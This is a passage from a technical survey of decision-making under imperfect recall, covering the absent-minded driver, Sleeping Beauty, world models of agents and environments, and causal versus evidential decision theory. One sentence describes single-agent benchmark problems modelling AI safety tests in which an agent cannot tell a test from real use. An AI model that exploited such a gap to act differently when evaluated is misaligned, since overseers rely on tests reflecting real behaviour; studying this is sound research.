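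A second review doesn't restore the plan either. A driver who has switched to p = 1/3 should have a credence of 3/4 in the first exit, and he then prefers p = 1/2. The only policy he would keep on review is p = 4/9, which is worth about 1.19 when evaluated in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein call a policy "time consistent" if, at every information set the agent reaches, no other policy for the rest of the problem looks better. With perfect recall, the time-consistent policies are exactly the best ones, but this driver's best policy is not time consistent.

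### Choosing at one exit only

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there is no paradox. The calculation above lets the driver choose p for both exits while he is at only one of them, but in their view he "can determine the action only there, and not at the other intersection".

Let q be the probability of driving on at the other exit, which he takes as given, and let his credence be α = 1/(1 + q). Exiting now pays 4 if he is at the second exit and 0 otherwise. Driving on pays 4 − 3q on average if he is at the first exit and 1 if he is at the second. The two options are worth

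- exit: 4q/(1 + q)
- drive on: (4 − 2q)/(1 + q).

At q = 2/3, exiting and driving on are both worth 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. If q were higher he would rather exit, and if it were lower he would rather drive on, so he would not keep to a plan with any other q.

The two calculations agree for a general reason. The difference between driving on and exiting is (4 − 6q)/(1 + q), where the numerator is the slope of V and the denominator is the average number of exits he meets per trip. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, prove the corresponding result for all decision problems of this kind. The value of a single departure from the policy, times the average number of visits to the information set, equals the slope of the policy's advance value in that direction. At the best policy, the slope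 is not positive in any direction, so no single departure helps.

The plan's apparent value still rises from 4/3 in the bar to 1.6 at an exit. A companion note by Aumann and colleagues, *The Forgetful Passenger*, illustrates such a shift. A passenger rides with a driver who tosses a fair coin at each exit, so they pass both exits a quarter of the time. A ticket costs $30 and pays $100 if they do. A ticket bought at the start loses $5 on average. But if the passenger can buy one at every exit and can't tell the exits apart, buying each time gains $5 per trip on average. The ticket bought at the first exit still loses money on average, but a passenger who reaches the second exit has an even chance of winning, and buying at every exit includes that better ticket. The passenger would therefore refuse a ticket at the start but buy one at each exit, without having learned anything new or made a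 mistake.

Economists still use Aumann and colleagues' approach. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) applies it to a negotiation in which the person receiving offers doesn't know which round it is. In equilibrium, this person chooses the probability of accepting the current offer, taking as fixed what they would do if bargaining continued.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, were not persuaded by Aumann and colleagues' solution. They ask why the driver should think that changing his mind at this exit is no evidence about what he does at the other, when his circumstances there are identical. They also think the paradox is strongest for a driver who can't randomize. His best plan is always to drive on, which gives him a credence of 1/2 in being at each exit. Exiting this once then looks worth 2, against 1 for driving on. If he plans always to exit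 instead, he must be at the first exit, and driving on this once looks worth 4. He therefore has a reason to depart from either plan, even though he controls only one exit at a time, so the solution works only if he can randomize.

The solution also depends on what the driver can tell at each exit. Piccione and Rubinstein mention someone who recognizes the first exit but, at the second, can't tell which one he has reached. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board allows for this kind of one-sided confusion and constructs a case in which the best advance plan is no longer best when it is time to act.

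### Thirders and halvers

The credence of 3/5 is disputed. The best-known version of the dispute concerns Sleeping Beauty, who goes to sleep while experimenters toss a coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she forgets the first waking before the second. "Thirders" think her credence in heads when she wakes should be 1/3, because a third of wakings follow heads. "Halvers" think it should be 1/2, because she knew all along that she would wake.

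Tewolde and colleagues define a general form of each view. "Generalized thirding" gives each point in an information set a credence proportional to how often the agent reaches it, which yields 1/(1 + p) for the first exit. "Generalized double halving" takes the advance probability of each complete trip that passes through the information set, rescales these probabilities to add up to 1, and divides each trip's probability equally among its points in the set. At p = 2/3, a third of trips end at the first exit and two-thirds include both exits, so the credence in being at the first exit is 1/3 + (1/2)(2/3) = 2/3.

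Piccione and Rubinstein give a betting argument against halving. Suppose someone offers Beauty a bet at every waking that wins $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. If her credence in heads is 1/2, she accepts every time. She wakes once after heads and twice after tails, so she loses an average of 45 cents per experiment.

This argument assumes that Beauty evaluates each bet by itself. Causal decision theory tells her to do so, since accepting now doesn't cause her to accept at another waking. Evidential decision theory treats her choice now as a sign that she makes the same choice at every such waking. An evidential halver counts a loss of $2 after tails and refuses the bet. A belief rule therefore has to be judged together with a decision rule. For the driver, the four combinations give:

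| Belief rule | Decision rule | Probability of driving on | Worth in the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirding | Causal | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Double halving | Evidential | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Double halving | Causal | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| Thirding | Evidential | 0.53 | 1.28 |

In the causal rows, the driver is indifferent between exiting and driving on, given that he uses the same probability p at the other exit. In the evidential rows, he assumes that any p he picks applies at both exits, and he recalculates his credence for each p.

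Only the first two combinations agree with the advance plan. An evidential thirder counts every trip that includes both exits twice. Since every trip with a nonzero payoff includes both exits, he is too keen to avoid the motel and exits too often. A causal halver thinks it more likely that he is at the first exit, so he drives on too often. An evidential halver computes 4p − 3p², as he did in the bar, so he also keeps to the best plan when he can't randomize.

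Schwarz (2008) argues in *The Absentminded Driver* that the paradox arises only for thirders, while Piccione and Rubinstein think it arises on either view. They turn the halver's belief into a credence of 2/3 that he is at the first exit, hold it fixed, and choose p afresh for both exits, which gives p = 5/12. A halver can resist this by using only probabilities for complete trips. But he must then accept that, given that he is at the first exit, his credence that he is about to turn off is 1/2, which is odd because his own policy makes the chance 1/3.

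Under the two combinations that agree with the best advance plan, an agent can also be satisfied with a worse one. Tewolde and colleagues give an example in which an agent faces the same choice of left, center or right up to twice, and earns 5 by going left the first time and right the second, as long as it then makes a suitable later choice. A causal thirder whose policy is always to go center earns nothing but sees no reason to change, because going left or right only once never earns the 5. An evidential halver notices that tossing a coin between left and right both times is worth 5/4. But it can also get stuck, at a policy worth 1, if reaching 5/4 would require changing its rule in two information sets at once. The best advance plan always passes both tests, so they can rule out a policy but can't establish that it is the best.

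### Forgetting what one has learned

Time inconsistency can also arise without absentmindedness. Piccione and Rubinstein describe an agent that is placed at random on one of two branches, learns which one, and then decides whether to stop or go on. If it goes on, it forgets the branch and has to choose left or right. Its best advance plan is to stop on the first branch, but on the second to go on and choose right. Once it learns that it is on the first branch, it would rather go on and choose left.

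Pierpaolo Battigalli objected that the agent can't plan this, because it will have forgotten the change of plan by the time it has to choose. Piccione and Rubinstein answered that a person who can't memorize a detailed report may still remember what to do about it, just as an officer who can't describe a battlefield by radio may still be able to send an order to fire. In that case, though, the agent carries one more bit from one step to the next, so z should have had two values at the last choice. Whether the agent can revise its plan depends on what its state can hold, so the modeler has to specify that state.

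Piccione and Rubinstein also identify a class of problems without this trouble. In these problems, the agent isn't absentminded, and whenever it can't distinguish two histories that first diverge at a chance event, it has passed through the same information sets on both. A policy is then time consistent exactly when it is optimal. The agent may forget its own actions, but it never forgets what it has learned about chance events.

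### Putting the driver's memory into the world

Adding the driver's state to the world state does very little, because the driver's state is the same at both exits. "First exit" becomes "first exit, with the driver in state z", and "second exit" changes in the same way. An ordinary POMDP solver still assumes full memory, so it returns the policy "drive on, then exit". That policy is worth 4, but the driver can't carry it out.

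Once the modeler again requires the action to depend on z alone, the best plan is p = 2/3, and finding it requires no belief about the driver's location. That plan is enough if the driver follows instructions from the bar.

It does not supply the driver's belief at the exit. The belief state gives the car's position at a particular step, and there is no step at which the car is at the first exit with probability 3/5. What the driver doesn't know is which step it is. A thirder's answer comes from counting how often the agent state occurs:

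P(first exit | z) = P(z at the first exit) ÷ [P(z at the first exit) + P(z at the second exit)] = 1/(1 + p).

This looks like Bayes' rule, but the denominator is the expected number of times z occurs on a trip, which is more than 1. Bayes' rule applied to complete trips changes nothing, since every trip reaches at least one exit. The puzzle arises because one agent state occurs at two points in the same history, and a belief over S alone therefore leaves out its source. The joint state contains the information needed to count the occurrences of z, but only if the modeler marks which part belongs to the agent.

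Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, proposes to avoid the puzzle by describing every problem so that no information set contains two points on one path. He replaces the driver with two agents, equally likely to act first, who each take the other's behavior as given. If both use the same policy, the equilibrium is p = 2/3. However, Piccione and Rubinstein point out that this game has another equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always drives on. Its expected payoff is 2, because half the time the agent that drives on acts first and the other then takes the exit home. The driver can't achieve this, so the two-agent model is equivalent to the original only if the modeler also requires both agents to use the same policy.

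*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) shows how to write this requirement into a model. An influence diagram is a graph of chance events, decisions and payoffs, with arrows for what affects or informs what. In an ordinary diagram, a forgetful agent, which forgets what it chose first, looks the same as an absentminded one, which can't tell whether it has already made a decision. The paper adds a node for each decision rule. The forgetful agent has a separate rule for each decision, while the absentminded agent has one rule with arrows to both decisions.

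Memory loss is only one way to end up in the driver's position. Piccione and Rubinstein note that someone could have a perfect mental picture of every intersection and still fail to work out that he is at the seventeenth. Spohn (2025), in *The Puzzle of the Absent-Minded Driver is Not about Absent-Mindedness*, argues that the puzzle is about alternatives that the driver can pick out only with words such as "here" and "now". On that account, a better memory would help the driver only if it made his state at the second exit different from his state at the first.

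### How hard it is to find a good plan

One line of calculus solves the driver's problem, but larger problems of this kind are much harder. The advance value of a policy is always a polynomial in the policy's probabilities, such as 4p − 3p² for the driver. Tewolde and colleagues show that any polynomial over sets of probabilities is also the value function of some problem with imperfect recall, so planning for forgetful agents is as hard as maximizing polynomials in general.

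With perfect recall, an algorithm can find the best plan for a single agent in time polynomial in the size of the decision tree. Without it, even deciding whether some plan reaches a given value is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can handle every case unless P = NP. One proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for variables that satisfy a list of clauses with three variables each. Chance picks a clause, and the agent assigns a value to each of its variables in turn, earning 1 if the values satisfy the clause. The agent knows which variable it is assigning, but not which clause was picked or what values it has already assigned. It therefore has to follow the same rule for that variable in every clause, and it can be sure of earning 1 only if a single assignment satisfies them all. The agent in this proof is not absentminded, so ordinary forgetting is enough to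 make planning hard.

Finding a policy that a causal thirder would keep is probably easier. No small change in probabilities gives a first-order improvement on such a policy, and programs can search for one by repeatedly making small improvements. For evidential halvers, even a good approximation cannot be computed efficiently in general, under a standard assumption of complexity theory. Tewolde and colleagues ask whether this counts in favor of the causal combination, at least for some purposes. This difference may be a reason to use the causal combination in software, but it has little bearing on what the driver ought to believe.

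Some multiplayer games with imperfect recall have no equilibrium in the usual sense. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) extends to these games the idea that an agent controls only its present choice, and proves that an equilibrium based on this idea always exists.

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tests algorithms on 61 single-agent problems. Some represent safety tests of AI agents in simulation. Such an agent is in the driver's position if it can't tell a test from real use and doesn't remember whether it has already been tested. Other problems concern systems that must delete private information, and the rest are random.

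Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the best plan when it finishes, finished only on tiny problems. Gradient methods, which adjust the policy's probabilities to raise its value, handled much larger ones. Regret matching, which researchers had previously used mainly for two-player games such as poker, was the fastest method. It often converged orders of magnitude faster than the gradient methods and found policies at least as good. For each information set, it keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than the current policy, then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals.

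## A controller that resets and holds: models of the world, the agent and both together

The absent-minded driver knows the road, the payoffs and his own policy. Most agents have to learn how their world works from a record of what they did and what they then observed. One record can support several different models, and Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, distinguish three by what each has to predict:

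- An environment model predicts future observations, given the history and any sequence of future actions.
- An agent model predicts future actions, given the history and any sequence of future observations.
- A joint model predicts the future record of actions and observations together, given only the history.

In each model, two histories belong to the same state if they lead to the same predictions. For the environment model, histories h and h′ share a state when

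P(future observations | future actions, h) = P(future observations | future actions, h′)

for every possible sequence of future actions, including sequences that the agent would never choose. These states are the smallest memory that predicts as well as the whole history does, so their number shows how hard the prediction task is. The method comes from computational mechanics, a field that looks for the simplest machine that can reproduce a process.

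### A hidden bit with a noisy readout

In Baltieri and colleagues' example, the world is a single hidden bit. Action 0 resets the bit by tossing a fair coin, and action 1 holds it as it is. After either action, the agent gets a reading that is wrong with a fixed probability, say 20%. Holding, like listening in the tiger problem, gives the agent more evidence without changing the world.

Each reading of 1 multiplies the odds that the bit is 1 by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, and each reading of 0 divides them by 4. An agent that starts from even odds, keeps holding and keeps reading 1 goes through these beliefs:

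| Readings of 1 so far | Belief that the bit is 1 | Chance that the next hold gives another 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.680 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 0.765 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.791 |
| 4 | 0.996 | 0.798 |

If the belief is p, the chance in the last column is 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p. This chance rises with p, so different beliefs give different predictions for a hold and need separate states. The belief keeps getting closer to 1 without reaching it, so the environment model has infinitely many states, although the world itself has two.

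### Adding the controller

The controller that Baltieri and colleagues connect to this world works like the plan graph for the tiger problem, with three modes:

- In reset mode, it resets the bit and goes to first-hold mode.
- In first-hold mode, it holds. If it reads 1 it goes to second-hold mode, and if it reads 0 it returns to reset mode.
- In second-hold mode, it holds once more and returns to reset mode whatever it reads.

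The agent model has three states, one for each mode. Reset mode differs from the two hold modes in its next action. The hold modes differ from each other because, after a reading of 1, the agent holds again in one and resets in the other.

The joint model has five states:

| Mode | Belief that the bit is 1 | Action | Chance of reading 1 | After a 1 | After a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | Any | Reset | 0.50 | First hold, 0.80 | First hold, 0.20 |
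| First hold | 0.80 | Hold | 0.68 | Second hold, 0.94 | Reset |
| First hold | 0.20 | Hold | 0.32 | Second hold, 0.50 | Reset |
| Second hold | 0.94 | Hold | 0.76 | Reset | Reset |
| Second hold | 0.50 | Hold | 0.50 | Reset | Reset |

Nine combinations of mode and belief can occur, and five of them are in reset mode. The joint model merges those five because the controller is about to toss the coin again, which makes its belief about the old bit useless. An environment model has to keep them separate because another agent might hold at that point.

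If an environment state and an agent state together are enough to predict the joint record, the joint model has at most as many states as there are such pairs. Here the environment model has infinitely many states and the agent model has three, so this gives no finite limit on the size of the joint model.

### What the joint model determines

Baltieri and colleagues also define a restricted environment model, which makes predictions only for actions that the agent might take after a given history. Any other action leads to a "sink", a state that outputs only an error symbol and has no exit. For this controller, the restricted model has six states, one for each of the five joint states plus the sink.

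Their main theorem is that the joint model always determines the restricted environment model. Suppose two histories share a joint state, so that they give every future record the same probability. For an action a that the agent might take next, the chance of observation o is

P(o | a, h) = P(a, o | h) ÷ P(a | h),

and both quantities on the right are the same for the two histories. If the agent never takes a at that point, P(a | h) is zero for both histories and both go to the sink. After a possible action and observation, the two longer histories again share a joint state, so the argument applies to the next step, and so on. It follows that the restricted model never has more than one state beyond those of the joint model.

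Restricting the model removes some states, but it can also split one state into two. Suppose the controller has just reset the bit and read 1. Its belief that the bit is 1 is 0.80, and it is about to hold. If it had instead reset and then held twice, with readings of 1, 1 and 0, its belief would also be 0.80, but it would be about to reset. The full environment model puts these two histories in one state because the bit is equally likely to be 1 in both. The restricted model separates them because a different action is possible in each. Although it is nominally a model of the environment, it therefore also records the controller's mode.

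### Planning with a model of one's own runs

The joint model does not determine the full environment model. A second world could be identical except that a third hold in a row breaks the readout. The controller never holds three times in a row, so its runs would have the same statistics in both worlds, and no amount of data from them could be used to distinguish the two.

This doesn't affect predictions of what the controller will do and see, but it matters to a designer who wants a better controller, such as one that identifies the bit as reliably as possible. One reading is right 80% of the time, and a majority of nine readings is right 98% of the time. A planner with the restricted model can't find the plan of holding eight times, because the model sends the third hold to the sink. The sink at least marks the third hold as missing from the data. A neural network trained on the same record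 would usually return a probability for the third hold without any sign that the data had never tested it.

Baltieri and colleagues similarly suggest that interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute, should ask whether the belief-like states they find inside a network are states of an environment model, an agent model or a joint model. A network can predict the controller's record perfectly and still contain nothing that a planner could use to evaluate a long run of holds.

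But a smaller model can make planning easier. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) had a language model predict the results of moves by a simulated robot arm that rearranges blocks. They compared a search over all moves with a search over "affordances", moves the arm could be expected to complete, such as lifting a block with nothing on top. With three blocks, the full search found no reward within its budget of four simulations, while the restricted search needed an average of 2.75 simulations over four runs. But if the restricted set leaves out a move the task requires, the search never succeeds, so Khetarpal and colleagues suggest giving the omitted moves a small probability.

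In the reset-and-hold example, the same remedy makes both the joint model and the restricted environment model infinite, because a controller that takes the wrong action 1% of the time can hold any number of times in a row. But a run of ten holds requires at least three wrong actions, so fewer than one reset in a million would begin one. The formal definition depends only on whether an action has zero probability, while a program that learns from data also needs enough examples of the action.

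The record can be misleading even about actions the agent does take. According to *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026), a model that predicts outcomes from histories and actions does not automatically predict what would happen if someone set the action. The two predictions agree for this controller because its choices depend only on what it has already observed.

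If the controller's mode is added to the world state but the action remains a free input, the modeller can still evaluate a third hold, but the model still has infinitely many states. The five-state model requires adding the rule that picks the action as well, which leaves no action to vary. Treating agent and world as one system is enough to predict what will happen, but to find out what would happen under a different rule, the modeller has to keep track of which part of the system is the agent's choice.

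### Agents that can pursue many goals

Other theorems seem to support the opposite conclusion. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals must encode how its environment responds to every action.

They assume that the agent sees the state of the world, and that the world has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, with fixed transition probabilities. The agent takes a goal as input and never randomizes. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state or taking a certain action there, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, where δ is its failure rate.

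In the proof, a questioner offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose that taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a probability of 0.3, which the questioner doesn't know. For each bet, the questioner picks a number r and gives the agent the goal of taking a in s ten times, returning to s between tries, and ending up in s′ either at most r times or more than r times. The agent's first action commits it to one of these two outcomes. An ideal agent bets on "more than r" when r is 0, 1 or 2, and on "at most r" from 3 upward, because 3 is the median number of successes. The questioner can infer from this switch that the probability is about 0.3. With 100 tries, the switch comes at 30 and gives a more precise estimate.

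For an imperfect agent, the error in the estimate is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ],

where P is the true probability. At P = 0.3, an agent with a failure rate of 10% on goals of up to 101 steps encodes this probability to within about 0.07. So does an agent with a failure rate of 90% on goals of up to 901 steps. Even poor performance requires an accurate model if the goals are long enough.

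Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method in a random world of 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The theorem shows only that the agent's policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

The goals must be both broad and long-term. Richens and colleagues also show that an agent can be perfect at every goal that concerns only the next state even though its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities. An agent with a single long-term goal falls in between. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate that an observer who starts out completely ignorant of the transition probabilities gains information about them equal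 to the number of states times log₂ of the number of actions by learning the best policy for one reward function. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, whereas a full description of the world requires 1,900 separate probabilities.

Real agents are also better at some things than others. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider deterministic agents that choose actions using only the current state and the goal. They prove that if such an agent is not optimal, then for any failure rate below 100%, it will exceed that rate on some long goal. They therefore test one transition at a time and draw conclusions only about those that pass. Their main algorithm takes the true transition probability as an input, so it can check an agent against a known world but can't be used to learn how an unknown one works.

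### When the agent cannot see the state

Richens and colleagues left open whether their theorem holds when the state is hidden, as it is in the reset-and-hold world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to hidden states and to agents that randomize, provided the failure rate is below one half. The result holds even if every state of the world looks the same to the agent.

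This is less surprising given that the goals refer to hidden states, so an agent can achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. In Cifuentes's proof, the best agent picks one side of the bet and then moves at random, so it only needs to know one thing about the world, the probability in question. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could be optimal without knowing anything about the hidden states.

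*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses goals in which the agent bets on what it will observe after a fixed sequence of actions, and the agent has to perform well only on average. The reset-and-hold world shows why such bets require memory. Suppose one agent has reset and held once, with readings of 1 and 1, and another has reset and held twice, with readings of 0, 0 and 1. Their latest readings are the same, but the first agent believes the bit is 1 with probability 0.94, and the second with probability 0.20. If they hold again, the chance of reading 1 is 76% for the first agent and 32% for the second. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the two histories makes the same bet after both. Betting on 1 is right after the first history, but after the second it wins only 32% of the time, while betting on 0 would win 68%.

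Nayebi proves that an agent with low average losses on such bets must distinguish these histories. Simple bets show only which outcome the agent considers more likely, but bets at a range of odds reveal its probabilities. These probabilities describe observations and don't identify the hidden mechanism, since different mechanisms can produce the same observations. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav reach a similar conclusion for agents that are optimal on a rich class of goals. They assume the world can be reset, which lets a questioner recreate a history and probe the agent again. Recreating the history only approximately adds a small error.

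### Whether the results conflict

The theorems about general agents don't contradict the reset-and-hold example, because the controller doesn't meet the assumptions of any of them. It doesn't accept goals, and if asked to hold ten times in a row, it would fail every time. An agent that does meet Richens and colleagues' assumptions can take any action in any state when some goal requires it, so restricting the environment model to what the agent might do removes nothing.

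Some agents fall between these extremes. Khetarpal and colleagues prove that an agent competent only with the actions afforded to it encodes an accurate model of those actions, but their theorem does not cover other actions. As Nayebi remarks, no theorem of this sort can show that an agent must represent differences that none of its goals depend on.

The results also use different evidence. Richens and colleagues recover the model from the agent's policy by giving the agent new goals and observing its first move. Baltieri and colleagues' joint model describes the record of one agent behaving in one way. A very capable agent that has spent a year on a single goal may leave a record with the same gaps as the controller's, even though its policy encodes the missing information. A developer who fits a model to that agent's logs would miss what the agent could reveal if given other goals.

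## A choice that shares a hidden cause with its outcome

Someone who sees the reset-and-hold controller hold the bit should expect the same reading as someone who makes it hold the bit. The two expectations can differ when a hidden cause affects both the agent's choice and the outcome.

A POMDP rules out such a hidden cause, because the world state s can affect the agent's action a only through the history h. By Bayes' rule, P(s | h, a) = P(s | h), so the agent's choice of a tells it nothing about the world. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, drop this condition. In their "physicalistic" model the agent is part of its environment, and a fixed hidden state s contains facts about the agent that the agent itself can't see. The agent's model μ assigns the following probability to a hidden state and a series of actions and percepts:

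μ(s, a₁, e₁, …, aₜ, eₜ) = μ(s) · Π μ(aᵢ | s, hᵢ) · μ(eᵢ | s, hᵢ, aᵢ).

The product runs over the steps i, and hᵢ is the history before step i. A percept e is whatever the agent receives at one step, including any reward. The factor μ(aᵢ | s, hᵢ), which a POMDP does not have, is the agent's estimate of how likely it is to take action aᵢ if the hidden state is s.

### The parasite and the kitten

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a parasite that makes people ill and also attracts them to cats. Someone hands the agent a kitten, which is pleasant to pet and can't transmit the parasite. They adapted the example from an older problem in philosophy, the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. They changed the story because smoking really does cause cancer.

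Suppose that 20% of people are infected, and that infected people pet the kitten with probability 0.9 and others with probability 0.3. Petting adds 1 to a person's utility and infection subtracts 10. Out of 100 people, 42 pet the kitten, and 18 of those 42 are infected. Only 2 of the 58 who don't pet it are infected.

Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what the agent should expect if it learns that it will take that action, so it uses P(s | a). Causal decision theory treats the choice as an intervention, written do(a), that sets the action from outside. An intervention removes the factor μ(a | s) from the model, so the probability of infection stays at P(s).

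| Rule | Action | Chance of infection | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Pet | 0.43 | −3.3 |
| Evidential | Refrain | 0.03 | −0.3 |
| Causal | Pet | 0.20 | −1 |
| Causal | Refrain | 0.20 | −2 |

The evidential agent refrains from petting the kitten, while the causal agent pets it. Most people side with the causal agent because refraining gives up a pleasure and cures nobody. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, treats the problem as ordinary confounding, in which a common cause makes two things correlate. He proposes judging a decision theory by how well people would do on average if everyone had to follow it. If everyone followed the evidential rule, nobody would pet the kitten, 20% would still be infected, and the average would be −2, not the −0.3 each person expected.

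So far the physicalistic model has no advantage in choosing the action, since petting is also best in a POMDP with the infection in S. But after petting the kitten, the agent should believe the chance of infection is still 20% under the POMDP and 43% under the physicalistic model. The 43% applies even to a causal agent, because every agent treats its past actions as evidence. If a treatment that costs 3 prevents the loss of 10, the agent should buy it at 43% but not at 20%.

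### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected the agent to take both.

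Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and the agent initially believes the opaque box has a 50% chance of being full. For an evidential agent, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000. For a causal agent, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. The causal agent prefers both boxes whatever its initial belief, because the transparent box adds $1,000 in either case. The evidential agent prefers one box as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

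Many people who would pet the kitten would take one box here, since agents who do so usually leave as millionaires. Philosophers disagree about the choice, and Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey of 931 respondents in which 31% favored two boxes and 21% favored one. They argue that the best decision is the one that gets the most utility, which means petting the kitten and taking one box. By that standard, neither the causal nor the evidential rule is right in both problems.

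Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends the causal answer by describing predictors that could exist. Modest accuracy is enough, so a predictor could use ordinary statistical patterns in people's backgrounds. Neal argues that taking both boxes is clearly rational in that case. A nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the person's thoughts, and the person could not tell whether they were the simulation. Like the driver at the exits, they would be uncertain about their own location. Causal decision theory then recommends taking one box, because a simulated choice affects what goes into the box.

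### What the agent's rule affects

In Everitt and colleagues' formal version of Newcomb's problem, s is the content of the opaque box, and the probability of each choice depends on it. The mathematics is the same as for the kitten, although the money in the box doesn't influence the choice. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents the agent's decision rule as a variable separate from the decision. In Newcomb's problem, the rule affects both the decision and the prediction, and the prediction determines what is in the box.

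This makes it possible to intervene on the rule instead of the action. Changing the rule changes the prediction, so an agent that picks the best rule takes one box. In the same kind of diagram, the kitten problem has an arrow from the parasite to the rule but none back. A better rule can't cure the infection, so the same agent pets the kitten. Yudkowsky designed the theory in *Timeless Decision Theory* to give both answers. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) proposes a successor that treats the output of the agent's decision function as a logical fact and intervenes on that output. This matters when an agent plays against an exact copy of itself.

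If the modeller adds the agent's rule to the world state and runs an ordinary POMDP solver, the solver treats the rule as already settled and recommends taking both boxes. For it to recommend taking one box, the modeller has to represent the rule as something the agent's choice determines.

The theories also need different data, as MacDermott and colleagues explain. An evidential agent can estimate its values by watching similar agents choose. A causal agent needs a randomized experiment whose assignments the predictor could not have foreseen. No one yet knows what experiment would measure the effects of intervening on logical facts.

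### Three rules for a series of choices

When the agent acts more than once, Everitt and colleagues define three rules. Each one adds the expected utility of the next percept to the value of what follows, up to the end of a fixed lifetime. They differ in how the agent predicts the next percept:

- The action-evidential rule uses μ(e | h, a), so only the next action counts as evidence.
- The policy-evidential rule uses μ(e | h, π), where π is everything the agent plans to do for the rest of its life.
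- The causal rule uses μ(e | h, do(a)), so neither present nor future actions count as evidence.

There is only one causal rule because intervening on later actions gives no evidence about the next percept. All three rules require a time-consistent policy, one the agent will still want to follow when the time comes.

Everitt and colleagues' examples give these results:

| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
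|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| Newcomb with a chance to look first | Don't look, one box | Don't look, one box | Indifferent to looking, both boxes |
| Newcomb with a contract | Refuse, one box | Refuse, one box | Sign, one box |
| Kitten | Refrain | Refrain | Pet |
| Kitten and doctor | See the doctor | Don't see the doctor | See the doctor |

In the second problem, the agent can look into the opaque box before choosing. An evidential agent knows that it will take both boxes if it looks, because it will then learn nothing new about the contents from its choice. The action-evidential agent expects a 50% chance of finding the box full, so looking and then taking both boxes is worth $501,000 to it, compared with $990,000 for not looking. It would pay up to $489,000 to avoid free information. The policy-evidential agent already treats its plan to take both boxes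 as a sign that the opaque box is empty, so looking is worth only $11,000 to it.

The contract costs $300,000 to sign and commits the agent to pay $2,000 if it takes both boxes. The causal agent signs if it can do so before the prediction, because signing causes the predictor to fill the box. It then gets $700,000 instead of the $501,000 it expects otherwise. An evidential agent would take one box anyway, so it has no use for the contract.

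The two evidential rules give different answers about whether to see the doctor. Half of all agents are infected. Treatment lowers the agent's utility by 4 and prevents the illness, which would lower it by 10. Among agents that skip treatment, all of the healthy ones and 20% of the infected ones meet a kitten. Agents that meet the kitten pet it with probability 0.8 if they are infected and 0.2 if they are healthy.

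The two evidential agents value the plan of skipping the doctor and not petting a kitten differently. For the action-evidential agent, skipping the doctor is no evidence about infection, so it has a 40% chance of falling ill without meeting a kitten. If it meets one and doesn't pet it, its chance of infection is only 1/21. The plan is worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21), or about −4.3, so the agent goes to the doctor at a loss of 4. The policy-evidential agent counts its intention not to pet as evidence from the start. This lowers the 40% to 32% and raises the plan's value to −3.5, so it skips the doctor. The causal agent would pet the kitten and values skipping the doctor at −4.4, so it goes to the doctor.

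The policy-evidential result depends on an arbitrary detail. In the model, an agent that has fallen ill without meeting a kitten must still take a second action. This action has no effect, but the model gives "no" a probability of one half. If the agent had only one option at that point, the plan would be worth −5.1 and the policy-evidential agent would see the doctor too. Infected agents rarely meet a kitten, so they rarely get the chance to break a plan not to pet one.

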